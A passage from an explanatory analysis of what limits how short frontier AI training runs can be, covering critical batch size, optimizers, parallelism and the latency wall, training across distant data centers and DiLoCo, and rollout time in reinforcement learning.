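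Unlike the serial limit, this limit is economic, and it gives developers a reason to finish sooner when research speeds up. Forethought, for example, models a case in which algorithms become twice as efficient every month. At that rate, 1/g is about six weeks, and a developer that trained for three months would be overtaken by one that started later. Whether anyone could train a frontier model in six weeks depends on how many more chips a single run can use efficiently.

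## Why larger batches stop shortening a run

A developer with more chips can either split each batch into smaller shares or process a larger batch in each step. Smaller shares stop helping once they are too small to keep each chip busy. Larger batches avoid that problem, and they shorten the run as long as the extra progress per step reduces the number of steps needed. Past a certain size, a larger batch uses a lot more computation and saves few steps.

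### Gradient noise

Ideally, each step would follow the average gradient over all the text the model could learn from. A batch is a sample of that text, so its gradient differs from the average by chance, as an opinion poll differs from an election result. Researchers call this random error gradient noise. Doubling the batch size halves the variance of the noise.

When the batch is very small, the direction of each step is mostly noise in the gradient, and doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress per step. Once the batch is so large that any two random batches would give almost the same gradient, doubling it doubles the computation per step but barely changes the step.

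McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out where one case turns into the other. They approximated the loss (the model's error) near the current weights by a quadratic function. A step of size ε along the estimated gradient then changes the loss, on average, by

−ε|G|² + ½ε² × (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

Here G is the true gradient, H describes how the loss curves, Σ is the covariance of gradients from single examples, and B is the batch size. The first term is the gain from moving downhill. The second is the cost of overshooting, which noise increases by an amount that shrinks as the batch grows. With the best choice of ε,

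progress per step = maximum progress ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ B)

where the noise scale is tr(HΣ) ÷ GᵀHG, a ratio of noise to signal. A batch equal to the noise scale makes half the maximum progress, and a batch nine times larger makes 90%. The noise scale usually rises during training, because the true gradient shrinks as the model improves while the noise stays about the same. Large batches are therefore more useful late in a run than early on.

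### The trade-off between steps and data

Averaged over a whole run, the formula gives a relation between the number of steps S and the number of examples E that a model needs to reach a given level of performance:

(S/Smin − 1) × (E/Emin − 1) = 1

Smin is the number of steps the model would need with unlimited batches, and Emin is the number of examples it would need with very small ones. McCandlish and colleagues define the critical batch size, Bcrit, as Emin ÷ Smin. Since E = B × S, the relation can also be written as two formulas:

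S = Smin × (1 + Bcrit/B)

E = Emin × (1 + B/Bcrit)

At the critical batch size, a run takes twice the minimum number of steps and processes twice the minimum amount of data.

| Batch size | Steps | Data, and so compute |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ of critical | 5 × minimum | 1.25 × minimum |
| Critical | 2 × minimum | 2 × minimum |
| 4 × critical | 1.25 × minimum | 5 × minimum |
| 16 × critical | 1.06 × minimum | 17 × minimum |

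Raising the batch from a quarter of the critical size to the critical size cuts the steps by 60% and uses 60% more compute. The next fourfold increase cuts them by only 38% and uses 150% more. Around the critical batch size, further cuts in steps therefore start to require much more compute. A developer with compute to spare can use larger batches, but no amount of compute reduces the number of steps below Smin.

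McCandlish and colleagues tested the relation on image, language and game-playing models, training each at many batch sizes and tuning the learning rate separately for each size. Most of the results fit the curve well. The critical batch size ranged from about 20 examples for a small image model to thousands or millions for harder tasks, and the noise scale usually predicted it to within an order of magnitude. Later experiments found the same curve for Transformer language models. OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018) predicted that ever larger batches would probably become useful, because complex tasks tend to have noisier gradients, and that this would remove one possible limit on the growth of AI systems.

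### How the critical batch size grows

Whether that optimism was justified depends on how fast the critical batch size grows compared with the length of training. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) measured this on language models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

The team first trained each model on roughly 20 tokens per parameter, using a small batch of about 131,000 tokens, and recorded the loss it reached. They then counted how many steps the same model needed to reach that loss with other batch sizes, up to about 8 million tokens. If larger batches were perfectly efficient, doubling the batch size would always halve the steps. The team defined the critical batch size as the largest one that needed at most 20% more steps than this ideal.

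That definition is stricter than the one from 2018, which allows 100% more data than the minimum. For the 1.2-billion-parameter model, the 20% rule gives a critical batch size of about 1.3 million tokens, while the 2018 definition, Emin ÷ Smin, gives about 5.7 million based on the team's fitted curve. At 1.3 million tokens, the model needed only an eighth as many steps as with the small batch, but still more than five times the minimum number of steps.

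From the smallest model to the largest, training data grew 14-fold and the critical batch size 3.4-fold. To find out whether the model or the data was responsible, Zhang and colleagues varied one at a time. With the data fixed at about 3 billion tokens, larger models had almost the same critical batch size. With the model fixed at 302 million parameters, more data raised it about as much as before. Their fit is

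critical batch size ∝ D^0.47

where D is the number of training tokens. A likely reason is that a longer run reaches a lower loss, where the true gradient is weaker and more averaging helps.

The number of steps is the data divided by the batch size, so at the critical batch size

steps ∝ D ÷ D^0.47 = D^0.53

With ten times the data, batches can be about 3 times larger, but the run still needs about 3.4 times as many steps. With a hundred times the data, it needs about 11 times as many. Larger batches therefore offset roughly half of the growth in data on a logarithmic scale, and the rest lengthens the run unless each step gets faster.

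Zhang and colleagues measure batch size in sequences of 512 tokens. For a run of 100 billion training tokens, they forecast a critical batch of 4,973 sequences, or about 2.5 million tokens. A caption in their paper gives D, the number of training tokens, in billions, but their forecasts are only consistent with D in millions.

Other studies also find that the useful batch size grows with the amount of data, but they disagree on the exponent. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, fitted a formula in which the loss has separate terms for model size, batch size and number of steps. It gives the batch size that reaches the lowest loss on a fixed amount of data, D, which is a different quantity from the critical batch size. The formula assumes that this optimum doesn't depend on model size, and the fit shows it growing as D^0.57. Schaipp lists earlier estimates of the exponent from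 0.38 to 0.69. If developers scaled batch size by these exponents, training on ten times as much data would take between 2 and 4 times as many steps.

Compute efficiency also changes little near the optimal batch size. Schaipp finds that batch sizes within a roughly fourfold range around the optimum waste at most 5% of compute. A developer could therefore use about twice the optimal batch size and take about half as many steps, with about 5% more compute.

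### Increasing the batch during a run

The critical batch size changes during a training run, and a single value for the whole run hides how much. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured it at different points in the training of OLMo 1B and 7B, two open models from the Allen Institute for AI.

The team trained several branches from the same saved copy of a partly trained model, each on 2 billion tokens and with a different batch size. It raised the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size, then compared the losses. The critical batch size was the largest one whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the losses for smaller batches.

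For both models, the critical batch size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and then leveled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or about 17 million tokens. The noise scale underestimated these values by several orders of magnitude. Its derivation assumes plain gradient descent on a loss that curves equally in every direction, but developers usually train language models with Adam, which adjusts the step separately for each weight. The curve relating steps to data has held up better than the noise scale, which is a shortcut for predicting where that curve bends.

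These measurements suggest starting with small batches and enlarging them as the critical size grows, a method known as batch size warmup. Merrill and colleagues tested it on OLMo 1B over 608 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of mid-training. They started with 1,024 documents per batch and doubled that after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion. They also trained two models with fixed batch sizes for comparison.

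| Batch size (documents) | Steps saved | Final training loss | Loss on test questions (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 throughout | – | 2.5486 | 1.000 |
| 1,024, then 2,048, then 4,096 | 43% | 2.5433 | 1.008 |
| 4,096 throughout | 75% | 2.5506 | 1.019 |

Lower is better in both loss columns. Warmup slightly improved the training loss with 43% fewer steps, but its loss on answers to test questions was slightly worse. Each method was run only once, so differences this small may be partly chance.

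The run with large batches throughout needed only a quarter of the steps, and its final training loss was just 0.002 higher. A developer in a hurry might accept that, although the loss on test questions rose by about 2%. Batch-size warmup would save a larger share of the steps in a longer run, because the largest batches would cover more of it. Over 4 trillion tokens, the length of the original OLMo 1B run, the same schedule would save about 70% of the steps.

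Meta used the same idea at a much larger scale when it doubled the batch twice during the training of Llama 3.1 405B.

The plateau is harder to reconcile with the earlier results. If the critical batch size stopped growing at 17 million tokens, ten times the data would need ten times as many steps, not the 3.4 times the power law predicts. Merrill and colleagues point out that a fixed batch size chosen for a whole run should track the critical size averaged over that run, so longer runs would use larger batches as long as the critical size was still rising. They could not tell whether their curve would reproduce the power law.

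The plateau may also be partly due to the short test. A test of 2 billion tokens allows only about 120 steps at 17 million tokens per batch, and about 60 at twice that batch size. Changing the batch size disturbs training at first, so training with a large batch may not have had time to recover. The team acknowledges that longer tests could give larger estimates.

### Optimizers that allow larger batches

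The critical batch size also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. Most of the results so far come from runs that used Adam or its close relative AdamW. Both scale the change to each weight according to the recent size of that weight's gradients. They treat each weight separately, even though the weights in a layer are applied together as a matrix.

Newer optimizers use that structure. Muon takes a running average of a layer's gradients and adjusts it so that the update has about the same strength in every direction, instead of being dominated by a few. SOAP rotates the gradients into directions that are nearly uncorrelated, applies an Adam-like rule there, and rotates the result back.

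By 2025, researchers were reporting that Muon stayed efficient at batch sizes where AdamW gave diminishing returns, as *Muon* (2025) notes in reviewing earlier work. The largest detailed test comes from NVIDIA. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, trained a model with 30 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens, using AdamW with batches of 25 million tokens and Muon with batches up to three times larger:

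| | AdamW, 25M | Muon, 25M | Muon, 50M | Muon, 75M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate steps | 120,000 | 120,000 | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.4 | 73.7 | 74.8 | 74.0 |
| Coding average | 62.2 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 61.9 |
| Math average | 79.7 | 82.5 | 81.6 | 81.5 |
| Commonsense average | 81.9 | 82.4 | 82.3 | 82.6 |

The step counts are calculated from tokens and final batch size. With a third of the steps, Muon scored higher than AdamW on three of the four measures and slightly lower on coding. In a second comparison, a 72-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens reached a lower loss using Muon with batches of 50 million tokens than using AdamW with batches of 25 million. The Muon model's coding average was 4.5 points higher, but its math average was 3.3 points lower.

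These results show that Muon works with very large batches, but they show less clearly how much of the gain comes from Muon itself. Khona and colleagues report that AdamW gets worse as batch size grows, but their table of benchmark scores includes AdamW only at a batch size of 25 million tokens. They also used batch size warmup only in the large-batch runs, so the warmup may have contributed to the gains over the baseline.

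The type of model probably helped too. Both models were mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks of weights, called experts. The 30-billion-parameter model sent each token to 6 of 128 experts. With a batch of 75 million tokens, an average expert processed only about 3.5 million, while the parts that all tokens share processed the full batch. A model without experts might only tolerate smaller batches.

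SOAP did slightly better than Muon in tests with batches of up to 100 million tokens, but only after changes to the standard version. That version updates its rotation about every ten steps and leaves out the newest gradient. At large batch sizes, the weights changed too quickly for these delayed updates, and training failed on an 8-billion-parameter model. Updating the rotation at every step with current gradients fixed the problem. The new optimizers also need more computation per step than AdamW, and they work on whole matrices that developers normally split among chips. NVIDIA had to redesign how its software distributes the weights so that communication between chips would not cancel the savings.

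Theory supports the idea that changing the optimizer can move the limit, but it can't yet predict by how much. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) derives a critical batch size from gradient noise and Muon's settings. It defines this as the batch size that minimizes the total number of gradients computed, so its values are not directly comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues.

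### From small models to frontier runs

The NVIDIA runs used about 5 × 10²² FLOP each, a ten-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The gap in data is much smaller. Llama 3.1 405B trained on about five times as many tokens as the 30-billion-parameter model. If the critical batch size depends on data and hardly on model size, the gap in data is the relevant one.

The older scaling laws need a longer extrapolation. Zhang and colleagues trained on at most about 25 billion tokens, so applying their fit to Llama means extending it more than 600-fold. The extended fit gives a critical batch size of roughly 27 million tokens. Schaipp's formula gives an optimum of about 20 million, and another formula, which Schaipp derives from DeepSeek's 2024 scaling laws, gives about 100 million. Meta's largest batch, 16 million tokens, was smaller than all three. It is reassuring that the first two estimates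 are close, but the published formulas differ by up to a factor of five, so we can't use them to determine how few steps a frontier run could take.

The ceiling on batch size plausibly varies with the optimizer, the architecture and the length of the run. It is unlikely to be near the OLMo plateau for every run, since NVIDIA trained successfully with batches several times larger. The leading closed laboratories publish too little about their batch sizes for outsiders to check this at the frontier.

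Even a moderate increase in batch size could shorten a run considerably. At 40 million tokens per batch, twice Schaipp's optimum, Llama 3.1 405B would have needed about 390,000 steps instead of 1.2 million. At one second per step, that is four and a half days instead of two weeks, though Meta would have needed many more chips to finish each step that quickly. Frontier runs therefore take months partly because of the number of steps required, and partly because of how many chips developers have and how large a model they choose to train with them.

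The serial limit should still rise as runs grow. Developers commonly increase model size and data in equal proportion, so data grows with the square root of compute. If compute grows 5-fold a year, data grows about 2.2-fold. The number of steps then grows about 1.5-fold a year if it scales as D^0.53, where D is the amount of data, or 1.3-fold to 1.6-fold across the range of published exponents. At 1.5-fold a year, the number of steps would rise by a factor of about 3.6 in three years, unless optimizers improved or developers shifted away from longer pretraining. A threefold increase in usable batch size, like the one NVIDIA tested with Muon, would offset a little under three years of this growth. The minimum time per step determines whether those steps take days or months. It also determines the latency wall, which is the largest run that fits in a fixed time.

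## How fast chips can exchange data

The speed at which chips exchange data limits how short a training step can be. The amount of data they must exchange depends on how the developer divides the work among them.

### Four ways to divide the work

Epoch AI describes four ways to split a run. They differ in what the chips have to send one another and how often.

| Method | What each chip handles | What it sends | How often |
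|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Part of the batch | Gradients | Once per step |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some consecutive layers | Activations (the results one layer passes to the next) | At each boundary between groups of layers |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of each weight matrix | Partial results of matrix multiplications | After every one or two multiplications |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts in a mixture-of-experts model | Activations, to and from the chosen experts | In every layer |

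Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) argue in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* that there are only four ways to split training across chips. Chips can share a single matrix multiplication only by dividing the data or the weights. Any further splitting has to give different multiplications to different chips, by layer or by expert.

Pipeline parallelism needs the least communication, but it can leave chips idle, because later layers have to wait for earlier ones. If a whole batch passes through eight stages at once, only one stage is working at any moment. Developers therefore cut the batch into microbatches that follow one another through the pipeline. With p stages and m microbatches, the idle share of the time is

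(p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + m)

or 18% for 8 stages and 32 microbatches. A newer schedule fills the gaps by postponing some of the gradient calculations, but it still needs about twice as many microbatches as stages. Small microbatches keep a chip's arithmetic units less busy, so long pipelines also work best with large batches.

Tensor parallelism requires chips to exchange data so often that developers usually confine it to chips joined by very fast links, such as NVIDIA's NVLink, which connects the eight chips in an H100 server.

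Large runs combine several methods. Falcon-180B trained on 4,096 chips with 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism. That means 64 copies of the model, each spread over 8 groups of layers, with 8 chips sharing the matrices in each group:

64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096

With data parallelism alone, the cluster would have needed 4,096 copies of the model. Gradient traffic grows in proportion to the number of copies minus one, so it would have been 65 times as large. Each method creates more traffic the more it is used, but the degrees of parallelism multiply together to give the size of the cluster. Using a moderate amount of each method therefore moves less data than using a lot of one. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that, if network traffic were the only concern, a cluster 16 times larger should use twice as much data parallelism, twice as much pipeline parallelism and four times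 as much tensor parallelism.

### The largest efficient run

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulator that searches over these combinations for the smallest cluster that can finish a given run in three months. It accounts for data traffic both between and within chips. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications and additions in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its main memory, so it needs matrices with roughly 900 rows and columns to avoid waiting for data. Halving every dimension of a matrix multiplication cuts the arithmetic eightfold but the data only fourfold. As more chips share a run, each chip's matrices shrink until fetching the data takes longer than doing the arithmetic.

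The table shows how large a three-month run can get before utilization falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. Sparse models are mixtures of experts.

| Hardware | Dense model (FLOP) | Sparse model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 3 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| H100 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| H100, all delays cut tenfold | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| H100, NVLink speeds across the whole cluster | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
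| H100, both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |

The H100 has a lower limit than the older A100 because its arithmetic improved more than its memory and network did. The last three rows are hypothetical. For a dense model, either hypothetical improvement alone raises the limit by a factor of 5 to 20, and the two together raise it by a factor of 2,500.

If the compute used in the largest training runs keeps growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, it will reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in late 2027. Finishing such a run in three months would take about 6 million H100s at 40% utilization, which is four times the capacity of the largest known site in November 2026.

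Training runs can exceed this limit, but they waste more of the hardware. When bandwidth (the amount of data a link can carry per second) is the bottleneck, utilization typically falls with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so doubling the cluster still makes training about 1.6 times faster. Latency, the minimum delay before any data arrives, is a stricter limit because once it is the bottleneck, adding chips no longer speeds up training.

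### The latency wall

A short calculation gives the latency wall, the largest run that fits in a fixed time.

A common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of compute is to train N parameters on 20N tokens. With B tokens per batch, that takes 20N ÷ B gradient steps. If the run has to finish in time t, each step can last at most

t × B ÷ (20 × N)

In a simplified Transformer, each layer involves two matrix multiplications in sequence, once on the way forward and again on the way back. Each must wait for the one before. The shortest possible step is therefore

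4 × layers × latency

Setting the shortest possible step equal to the time available gives the largest model that can finish:

N ≤ t × B ÷ (80 × layers × latency)

Assuming a latency of 9 microseconds, 120 layers and batches of 4 million tokens, Epoch AI estimates that a three-month run could train a model with at most about 400 trillion parameters, using roughly 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, no matter how many chips were available. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph got the latency figure by measuring a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for a matrix multiplication on an A100 and allowing for network delays of similar size.

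The estimate is rough because compute grows with the square of N, so halving the latency would quadruple the cap. In a separate study of the limits to AI scaling through 2030, Epoch AI puts the cap between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP. It expects power supply to limit growth first, then chip manufacturing.

### How short could a run be?

The same formula gives the minimum time for a model of a given size:

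t ≥ 80 × N × layers × latency ÷ B

For a dense model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, this comes to

80 × 10¹² × 120 × 0.000009 ÷ 4,000,000 ≈ 21,600 seconds ≈ 6 hours

The run would take 5 million steps of about 4.3 milliseconds each. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about five seconds per step, more than a thousand times longer. If Llama had 120 layers and the same latency as this run, its 1.2 million steps could in principle have taken under an hour and a half.

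Nobody has enough chips to train that fast. The 1-trillion-parameter run needs 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and finishing it in 6 hours would take about 14 million H100s at 40% utilization. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* estimated that the world's stock of AI chips was equivalent to 15.7 million H100s. Even all of those chips would not be enough, because utilization would be far below 40% so close to the latency wall.

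A more useful minimum is the shortest run that still uses its chips efficiently. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified formulas, the compute of the largest efficient run grows with the square of its duration. Their limit for H100s is 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months, which implies that a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP could finish efficiently in about a week on roughly half a million H100s. The table applies the same calculations to a run of 4.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the projected size of a frontier run in November 2026.

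| | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum set by latency | 6 hours | 1.5 days |
| Shortest efficient run on H100s | 1 week | 6 weeks |
| Run on the largest known site, at 40% utilization | 2.3 days, if possible | 80 days |

The largest site has more chips than a dense model could use efficiently in the smaller run, so 2.3 days is optimistic. The larger run could efficiently use more chips than the site has. Doubling the number of chips would roughly halve that run's 80 days, and utilization would drop sharply only beyond that point.

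Frontier runs take months mainly because developers have a limited number of chips and choose to train the largest models they can with them. Latency is far from being the limiting factor, though bandwidth is much closer. At frontier scale, a developer with unlimited H100s could cut a three-month run to about six weeks at good utilization, but going well below that would mean paying for a lot of idle hardware. The second premise, that more chips cannot shorten a run by much, is therefore false for today's runs, but it would become more accurate if runs grew and the technology stayed the same.

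### Testing the assumptions

These estimates are most sensitive to batch size. In the simplified formulas, both limits grow with the square of the batch size, but larger batches eventually save few training steps. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's main simulation, the batch grows with the sixth root of compute, reaching about 27 million tokens at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. This looks cautious, because their formula gives 9 million tokens for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, while Meta used 16 million. NVIDIA's tests with the Muon optimizer tripled the batch size, and under the simplified formulas a threefold increase would raise both limits ninefold.

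Using the faster growth that Zhang and colleagues found, Epoch AI calculates that utilization would start to fall at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁸. This stretches the evidence a long way, because a run of that size implies batches of around 340 million tokens and over 100,000 times as much data as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. An even steeper relation from DeepSeek's 2024 scaling laws would move the point to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider rather optimistic. At that scale, money would matter more than data movement, since even 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices.

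Adding layers has the opposite effect, since each one lengthens the chain of operations in a step. Both limits are inversely proportional to the square of the number of layers, so halving the depth would quadruple them. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph inferred from earlier models that developers increase depth roughly as the 0.27 power of the parameter count, but they found little research on how much quality a wider, shallower model would lose.

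Each expert in a sparse model processes only part of the batch, which makes its matrix multiplications smaller. But the simulation assumes that sparse models can be trained with larger batches, in proportion to the square root of the number of experts. On H100s, the net effect is a limit 3.5 times higher than for dense models, but this advantage disappears in the low-latency case.

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is also an assumption. Developers often use a higher ratio, because a smaller model is cheaper to run after training. With 80 tokens per parameter and the same compute, the model would be half as large and the dataset twice as large, so the latency minimum would double.

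NVIDIA's newer NVL72 systems put 72 chips in one fast-linked group instead of 8, a step toward the cluster-wide NVLink in the table. For connections outside the group, figures from Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* work out to 400 gigabits per second per chip. That is the same as in the H100 systems that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modeled, although the newer chips are much faster.

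### Training across distant data centers

A developer that cannot get enough power at one site may want to combine chips from several. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that clusters of 100,000 or more accelerators are already outgrowing single data centers. Distance adds latency, because light takes about 5 microseconds to travel through each kilometer of optical fiber. But developers can keep tensor and expert parallelism within each site and use only data parallelism between sites, so the long delay occurs only once per training step.

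NVIDIA tested training across distant sites with a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 chips, half in Chicago and half in Virginia, about 1,000 km apart. Each site combined its own gradients, then exchanged only the totals with the other site, sending them in chunks while other computation continued. Training ran at over 96% of the single-site speed, despite a round-trip delay of 21 milliseconds. According to Epoch AI, Google also split the training of Gemini 2.5 across data center buildings, though these were close together.

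Epoch AI analyzed a far larger case, in which 23 sites along 4,800 km of fiber would use 10 gigawatts of power to complete a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days. Each training step would take 4.8 seconds. A signal would cross the network in 24 milliseconds, but sending the gradients for 72 trillion parameters would bring each exchange to about 220 milliseconds. The run would take at most 5% longer than at a single site, and the network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centers.

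The links would have to carry 6 petabits per second. Microsoft's network between its AI data centers supports up to 400 terabits per second, a fifteenth as much, according to a company statement in the web notes *multicluster training*. The plan also assumes batches of 1.1 billion tokens, more than ten times larger than any in the experiments described in the previous section. With batches of 100 million tokens, each step would last about 0.43 seconds, and a 220-millisecond exchange could make training up to 50% slower. Faster links would shorten the exchange, but not below the 24 milliseconds the data takes to travel.

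Distance alone adds little to the minimum length of a run. Adding 24 milliseconds to each of the 1-trillion-parameter model's 5 million steps would raise the minimum training time set by latency from 6 hours to about a day and a half.

### Synchronizing less often

Sites can also exchange data less often than once per step. In DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps. The sites then average the changes to their weights, use the average like a gradient to update a shared model, and start again from the result. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston et al., 2025) reports simulations of training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. To spend half the time computing, training needed links of 126 gigabits per second with ordinary data parallelism, but only 2 gigabits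 per second with DiLoCo and an exchange every 100 steps.

The copies drift apart between exchanges, which can harm the model. Charles and colleagues compared the final loss with that of ordinary training on the same data, exchanging every 30 steps:

| Copies | 35M parameters | 2.4B parameters | 10B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1% | −0.4% | −0.2% |
| 2 | +0.7% | −0.1% | −0.2% |
| 4 | +2.0% | +0.3% | +0.3% |
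| 8 | +3.9% | +1.1% | – |

Negative numbers mean DiLoCo did better. Even a single copy gains from the extra update. The penalty for using several copies shrank as models grew to 2.4 billion parameters, but for four copies it was no smaller at 10 billion than at 2.4 billion. The team chose the settings for the 10-billion-parameter model by extrapolation, which may have reduced its quality somewhat. Small differences in loss can represent a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that going from one copy to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute, and that 10,000 copies might need six times as much compute for the same result.

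Google researchers have since removed the need for sites to wait for one another. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) let each group of chips train at its own pace while a central program merges whatever updates have arrived. They trained a 5-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens while simulating the failures of a cluster with 1.2 million chips. With eight groups, the cluster spent 88% of its capacity on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional system that can drop failed chips and continue. Average scores were almost the same on text tests (69.8 against 69.7) and slightly lower on image tests (58.6 against 59.4).

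The method also works over real long-distance links. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. Models trained this way are still far smaller than frontier ones. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) pointed out that earlier studies had mostly compared losses and rarely checked performance after fine-tuning. Douillard, Rush and colleagues say that their method does not hinder post-training.

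Spare chips elsewhere can shorten a run. In another of the team's experiments, a 2-billion-parameter model trained on four times its usual number of chip groups for half of its total computation. Training took 62% of the normal time, compared with 80% for ordinary data parallelism with the same extra chips. The theoretical minimum was 50%.

DiLoCo has less effect on the serial limit. Each copy still takes its steps in order, and each step still has to run forward and backward through every layer. DiLoCo reduces the number of steps only if it allows larger batches, which it seems to do. Charles and colleagues' fits imply that for a 10-billion-parameter model, the best batch size with two copies is about three times larger than with ordinary training, which would cut the number of steps by about two thirds. Their comparison used AdamW, so some of this gain may overlap with what developers can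 already get from Muon.

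## Serial time in reinforcement learning

In pretraining, the text for every step exists before the run begins. In RL, the model generates its own training data by attempting tasks, and this data should come from a recent version of the model. Each step therefore includes the time spent on these attempts, which is often much longer than the time spent updating the weights.

### One step of RL

A step starts with the current model attempting a batch of tasks. Each complete attempt, including any use of tools, is called a rollout. A grader scores the rollouts, for instance by running tests on the model's code or checking its answer to a math problem. The chips then adjust the weights so that high-scoring rollouts become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used method, the model attempts each task several times, and a rollout's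 score counts as high or low relative to the average for those attempts.

Chips can process a finished rollout faster than they can produce one, because all its tokens already exist and the calculations for different tokens can run in parallel. When producing a rollout, a language model writes one token at a time, each depending on all the tokens before it, so 128,000 tokens normally take 128,000 sequential passes through the model. At an illustrative 50 tokens per second, that takes 43 minutes. A model that uses tools also has to wait for a program to compile, a test to finish or a web page to load before it can choose its next action.

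Extra chips allow more rollouts to run at once but do little to speed up each one. Generating a token takes little arithmetic, but the chips have to read the model's weights from memory each time. *Laminar* (Sheng, Tong et al., 2025) found that generating the next token for a handful of rollouts takes nearly as long as for 64, and that splitting the model over more chips reduces this time only slightly.

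In synchronous training, the update waits for every rollout in the batch:

step time ≥ time for the slowest rollout + time to update the weights

### How long the slowest rollouts take

Generating rollouts takes up most of a typical step. *DORA* (Hu, Liu et al., 2026) puts its share at 50–80%. *Seer* (Qin, He et al., 2025) measured 63–87% across three production workloads at Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models.

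Much of that time goes to a few very long rollouts. Hu and colleagues found that the longest 1% of responses can be over ten times as long as the median. In one of the workloads that Qin and colleagues measured, a few long rollouts took up nearly half of the rollout time, while most chips were largely idle. Rollouts took 63% of the step in that workload, so waiting for the slowest ones took a little under a third of the step.

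Developers can't simply drop the slow rollouts, because these are often attempts at the hardest problems. A model trained without them would learn mostly from short rollouts on easy problems.

Tools also add delays. In *RollArt*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on software engineering tasks, each of which ran in its own isolated environment. A successful step took 366 seconds on average, of which text generation took only 54%, updating the weights 23%, and starting the environments 15%. When an environment failed, the average rose to 513 seconds. About one step in ten had such a failure in the team's production data, and at that rate failures would lengthen the average step by about 4%.

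### A worked example

Suppose an RL run needs 1,000 updates, and the slowest rollout for each update takes an hour. Ignoring the time for the updates themselves, synchronous training takes

1,000 × 1 hour ≈ 42 days

With eight-hour rollouts, it takes 333 days. More chips would allow more rollouts per update, but no more updates per day.

A developer can relax this limit by training on somewhat outdated rollouts. Staleness is the number of updates between the model that produced a rollout and the model that learns from it. If a developer accepts a staleness of up to k updates, the model can go through k updates while one long rollout is still running, learning from other rollouts in the meantime. The minimum time becomes roughly

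number of updates × time for the slowest rollout ÷ k

| Staleness allowed | One-hour rollouts | Eight-hour rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| None (synchronous) | 42 days | 333 days |
| 4 updates | 10 days | 83 days |
| 8 updates | 5 days | 42 days |
| 40 updates | 1 day | 8 days |

Training on rollouts that are one update old saves little time when rollouts are long. The chips can generate one batch while they train on the previous one, but each batch still has to finish before the next can start.

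The last row of the table matches a limit that Microsoft AI has used. Its *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a trillion-parameter model that uses 35 billion parameters for each token. During RL, the team sent new weights to the chips generating rollouts after every 5 gradient steps. It discarded any rollout generated with weights more than 8 updates (40 gradient steps) out of date.

The table assumes that a run needs 1,000 updates however stale the data is. If the run needed 1,500 updates at a staleness of 8, it would be 5.3 times faster than a synchronous run instead of 8 times faster.

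### Ways to shorten the wait

A developer can interrupt slow rollouts and finish them later, a technique called partial rollouts. In *APRIL*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) requested 512 rollouts per step, stopped generating as soon as 256 had finished, and trained on those. They saved the unfinished rollouts and resumed them in the next step with the updated model. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters generated 24–44% more tokens per second when trained with GRPO, but only 8–11% more with DAPO, a related method.

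In a partial rollout, one version of the model writes the beginning and a later version writes the end. In a typical step, about 40% of the tokens came from rollouts interrupted in earlier steps. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy was usually about the same as with ordinary training and sometimes higher. But their rollouts were at most about 16,000 tokens long, and they saw none that needed more than five model versions to finish. Sheng and colleagues found that mixing versions within a rollout slowed learning.

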